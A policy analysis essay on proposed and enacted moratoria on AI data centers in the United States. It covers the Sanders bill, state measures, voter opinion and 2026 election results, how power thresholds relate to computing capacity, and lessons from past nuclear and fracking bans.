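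Sanders's Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers, including those already under construction. The bill covers any data center that a company uses to develop or run AI models "at scale," a phrase it does not define. It also covers data centers that exceed 20 MW and can either deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cool their chips with liquid. Most ordinary racks need less than 20 kilowatts, while racks of AI chips often need far more.

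The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws meeting several conditions:

- the federal government must review and approve AI products before companies release them;
- workers must share in the economic gains from AI; and
- new data centers must not raise consumers' bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and must create union jobs.

Affected communities must also have the power to approve or reject each data center, which would require West Virginia to change its law. Even after all these conditions are met, Congress would have to end the moratorium expressly. A later Congress could also repeal it even if none of them had been met.

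Many of these conditions have little to do with the usual complaints at a zoning hearing. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sanders's office describes the bill as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity." In March, the Associated Press considered it unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, PBS, 2026).

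| Measure | Data centers covered | Length | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine's LD 307 | Above 20 MW | Until November 2027 | Vetoed |
| New York's order | 50 MW or more | Until a state study is finished | In force |
| New York's bill | 20 MW or more | One year | Passed; on its way to the governor |
| Texas's permit pause | All projects seeking state environmental permits | About eight weeks | Ended |
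| National bill | AI data centers | Until Congress ends it | Not passed |

### Public opinion and the November elections

In August 2026, the University of Texas and the Texas Politics Project asked 1,200 registered Texas voters about building a data center in their community. Bickerton reports that 41 percent would strongly oppose it and 16 percent would somewhat oppose it, while 10 percent would strongly support it and 20 percent would somewhat support it. The margin of error was 2.83 percentage points.

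That question measures opposition to a nearby data center, not support for a national limit. A voter can want the county to refuse a data center and still want the United States to have more computing capacity than China. Voters favored limits in 40 of 41 local ballot contests on November 3, but those results also don't show whether they would support a national limit.

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress that day. In *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections*, Data Center Watch (2026) used preliminary results to examine the positions of 393 winning congressional candidates. It found that 61 supported a ban or moratorium at some level of government, including 23 percent of the Democrats and 3 percent of the Republicans. Another 246 supported regulation or conditions. Of the rest, 68 had voted for a House bill on electricity costs but had no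 broader documented position.

These numbers make a national moratorium unlikely in the next two years. Only 57 of its potential supporters won House seats, and passing a bill there normally takes 218 votes. Some of the 57 may favor only local or state pauses. Opponents in the Senate could filibuster, raising the requirement there to 60 votes. President Trump, whose term runs until January 2029, would almost certainly veto the bill. He said in August that if he were a mayor or governor he would "absolutely want" a large data center, as quoted in ABC News' *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm* (2026).

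The current bill will expire when the new Congress meets in January, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again. A law on electricity bills or water use has many more likely supporters.

The elections could change state policy sooner. Twelve of the 34 winning governors Data Center Watch examined supported a ban or moratorium. The incoming governors of Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Michigan and New Mexico have called for pauses or conditional restrictions. Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire, the only Republican among the 12, has proposed a temporary pause in her state's 2027 budget. Most of these plans still need a legislature or an agency to act.

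Governors have also become more cautious without backing a moratorium. By October, Wes Moore of Maryland, who had promoted data centers, was proposing more safeguards (Willis and Wintrode, 2026, *Moore wanted to ‘supercharge’ Maryland data centers. Now he’s changing course*). CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say* (2026) reports that technology analysts expect Democratic victories in governors' races to slow construction.

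### What developers can offer

Most local objections concern bills, water, noise and land, and developers can often address them by paying for grid upgrades, using air cooling, moving generators away from homes or choosing a remote site. An offer of $80 million in community benefits from the developer of the 300 MW campus would equal 1 percent of the campus's $8 billion cost and be more than five times what Saline Township, Michigan, obtained.

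Governments that adopt moratoria often plan for this kind of bargain. *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026) draws on 17 guides to suggest what officials should ask for. Hochul's order required the state's development agency to publish guidance within 60 days on negotiating with developers, covering payments for local infrastructure, schools and child care.

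Some opponents will not accept a payment. A farmer may want the neighboring fields to remain farmland, and a quieter cooling system doesn't address the concerns of someone who fears losing a job to AI. But if enough other residents are satisfied, the developer may still win a majority on a five-member board of supervisors.

### Why megawatts are a poor measure of computing

Every numerical threshold in these moratoria is in megawatts, but the amount of computing a campus can do also depends on how much of its electricity reaches the chips and how efficiently the chips use it:

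computing capacity = *P* × *s* × *e*

Here *P* is the campus's power, *s* is the share that reaches the chips and *e* is the number of calculations they do per unit of energy. If better cooling raised that share from 60 to 80 percent at the 300 MW campus, the chips would get 240 MW instead of 180, and computing would increase by a third.

Newer chips make a larger difference. Suppose each year's chips do 40 percent more work per unit of energy than the previous year's. If the operator replaced all its chips after five years, the campus would do about 5.4 times as much computing with the same power, or about seven times as much with the better cooling as well. A county that had approved the campus would probably not vote on the new chips.

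A limit on megawatts would still slow the growth of computing. If power use would otherwise grow 22 percent a year and chip efficiency 40 percent, computing capacity would grow about 71 percent a year. Freezing power use would reduce that to 40 percent. After five years, the country's computing capacity would be about 37 percent of what it would have been without the freeze, but more than five times its starting level.

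The Sanders bill might limit computing more directly because it bans upgrades as well as construction. It does not define "upgrading," so a court might have to decide whether replacing old chips counts. If it does, companies would largely have to keep the chips they already have, but otherwise existing data centers could keep getting more powerful throughout the moratorium.

Size thresholds also exempt smaller sites. A company could build ten 49 MW data centers in New York, 490 MW in total, without falling under Hochul's order if the sites were far enough apart to count separately. Training one large AI model across all ten would be harder than on a single campus, but each site could handle users' requests on its own.

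### Building abroad

A national moratorium would limit computing capacity in the United States, but companies could build in other countries. In May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi. That is slightly more than the combined capacity of the US projects that Heatmap Pro counted as canceled after local opposition that year.

A resident who objects to a data center's noise or water use loses nothing if the company builds it in Abu Dhabi instead. For someone who wants to slow AI development, the move defeats much of the purpose, because Americans could still use AI models trained there.

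Sanders's bill tries to close this gap by banning exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, would qualify, so the ban would stop most such exports as soon as it took effect. Foreign companies could still buy chips that US export rules did not cover, including those that Chinese firms make for their own market. Congress would also have to override the objections of US chipmakers, which would lose many foreign customers.

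### How local victories could lead to national limits

Supporters of local refusals can reply that the refusals matter even if each one stops little computing, because they raise costs and give data center opponents experience, allies and a record of winning. Aton writes that varied local rules add time and expense, and that companies have difficulty lobbying hundreds of local governments. The Associated Press reports that the fights have united conservative ranchers and farmers with left-leaning environmental groups.

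Politicians seem to have noticed. *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) reports that AI advocates feared in July that New York's pause would embolden Democrats elsewhere. Several Democrats who favored pauses won governors' races that fall. Bickerton cites a Newsweek analysis in which members of Congress who supported data centers were more likely to lose than those who opposed them. But Republicans lost both chambers, so some of the supporters may have lost because of their party.

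The alliance could weaken when it has to agree on a national law. A rancher may drop an objection once a data center switches to air cooling, while an opponent of AI would still want it stopped. Construction unions, which often support Democrats, opposed New York's bill. Higher costs could also lead companies to ask Congress for a uniform national standard that is weaker than many local rules and overrides them.

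### The record of nuclear moratoria

More than a dozen states have restricted new nuclear plants at some point. In 1976, California banned them until the federal government approved a permanent way to dispose of high-level waste. Nearly half a century later, the country still had no permanent disposal site and the ban still applied. A moratorium can last for decades if lifting it depends on something developers cannot control, and they cannot control many of the conditions in the Sanders bill.

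The Supreme Court upheld California's moratorium on new nuclear plants in 1983 because the state had acted for economic reasons, and not to regulate radiation safety, which federal law reserved for the federal government. If Congress reserved AI safety in the same way, a state could more easily defend a data center pause based on electricity costs than one based on the dangers of AI. But a developer could also more easily satisfy a state that objected to the costs, by paying them.

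The nuclear industry stopped growing mainly because electricity demand grew more slowly than utilities had expected, construction and borrowing costs rose, and regulators added requirements after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. State bans mattered less, since utilities canceled every reactor they ordered from 1974 to 1978, including those in states without a ban. Opponents' lawsuits and hearings added to the cost of some plants, which supports the argument that delays can help stop an industry. But utilities also had less reason to build, whereas demand for AI computing is still growing fast.

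Existing reactors also produced more electricity after construction slowed. US nuclear plants generated about 40 percent more in 2019 than in 1990, even though the number of reactors fell from 112 to 96, mainly because operators ran them for more of the year and increased their output. Data center operators could similarly get more computing from existing sites by replacing chips. Wisconsin, Kentucky, Montana and West Virginia have since repealed their nuclear restrictions.

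### The record of fracking bans

New York's fight over fracking is the closest precedent for its data center pause. In 2008, Governor David Paterson ordered a new environmental review before the state would issue permits for large-scale fracking. The review relied on the same state law as Hochul's study and took almost seven years. Meanwhile, more than 150 towns adopted bans or moratoria, and the state's highest court upheld local bans in 2014. Governor Andrew Cuomo's administration announced a statewide ban that December, and the legislature made it law in 2020.

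In New York, local refusals helped produce a lasting state limit. Vermont, Maryland and Washington State also banned fracking, though Texas overrode the city of Denton's ban. But US natural gas production still grew by more than 40 percent between 2014 and 2024, and much of the gas came from Texas and from Pennsylvania, which borders New York. Because data centers are easier to relocate than gas wells, state bans on them may reduce national computing capacity even less than fracking bans reduced gas production, unless they cover most of the places with available power.

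Fracking opponents also sought a national ban, but neither chamber voted on the bills Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced in 2020. Both Democratic presidential nominees since then have promised not to ban fracking, partly because many Pennsylvania voters earn money from gas. Fewer people would lose permanent jobs under a data center moratorium than under a fracking ban, since a typical data center employs only about 50 people. The strongest resistance would probably come from construction workers, technology companies and counties that already depend on data center taxes.
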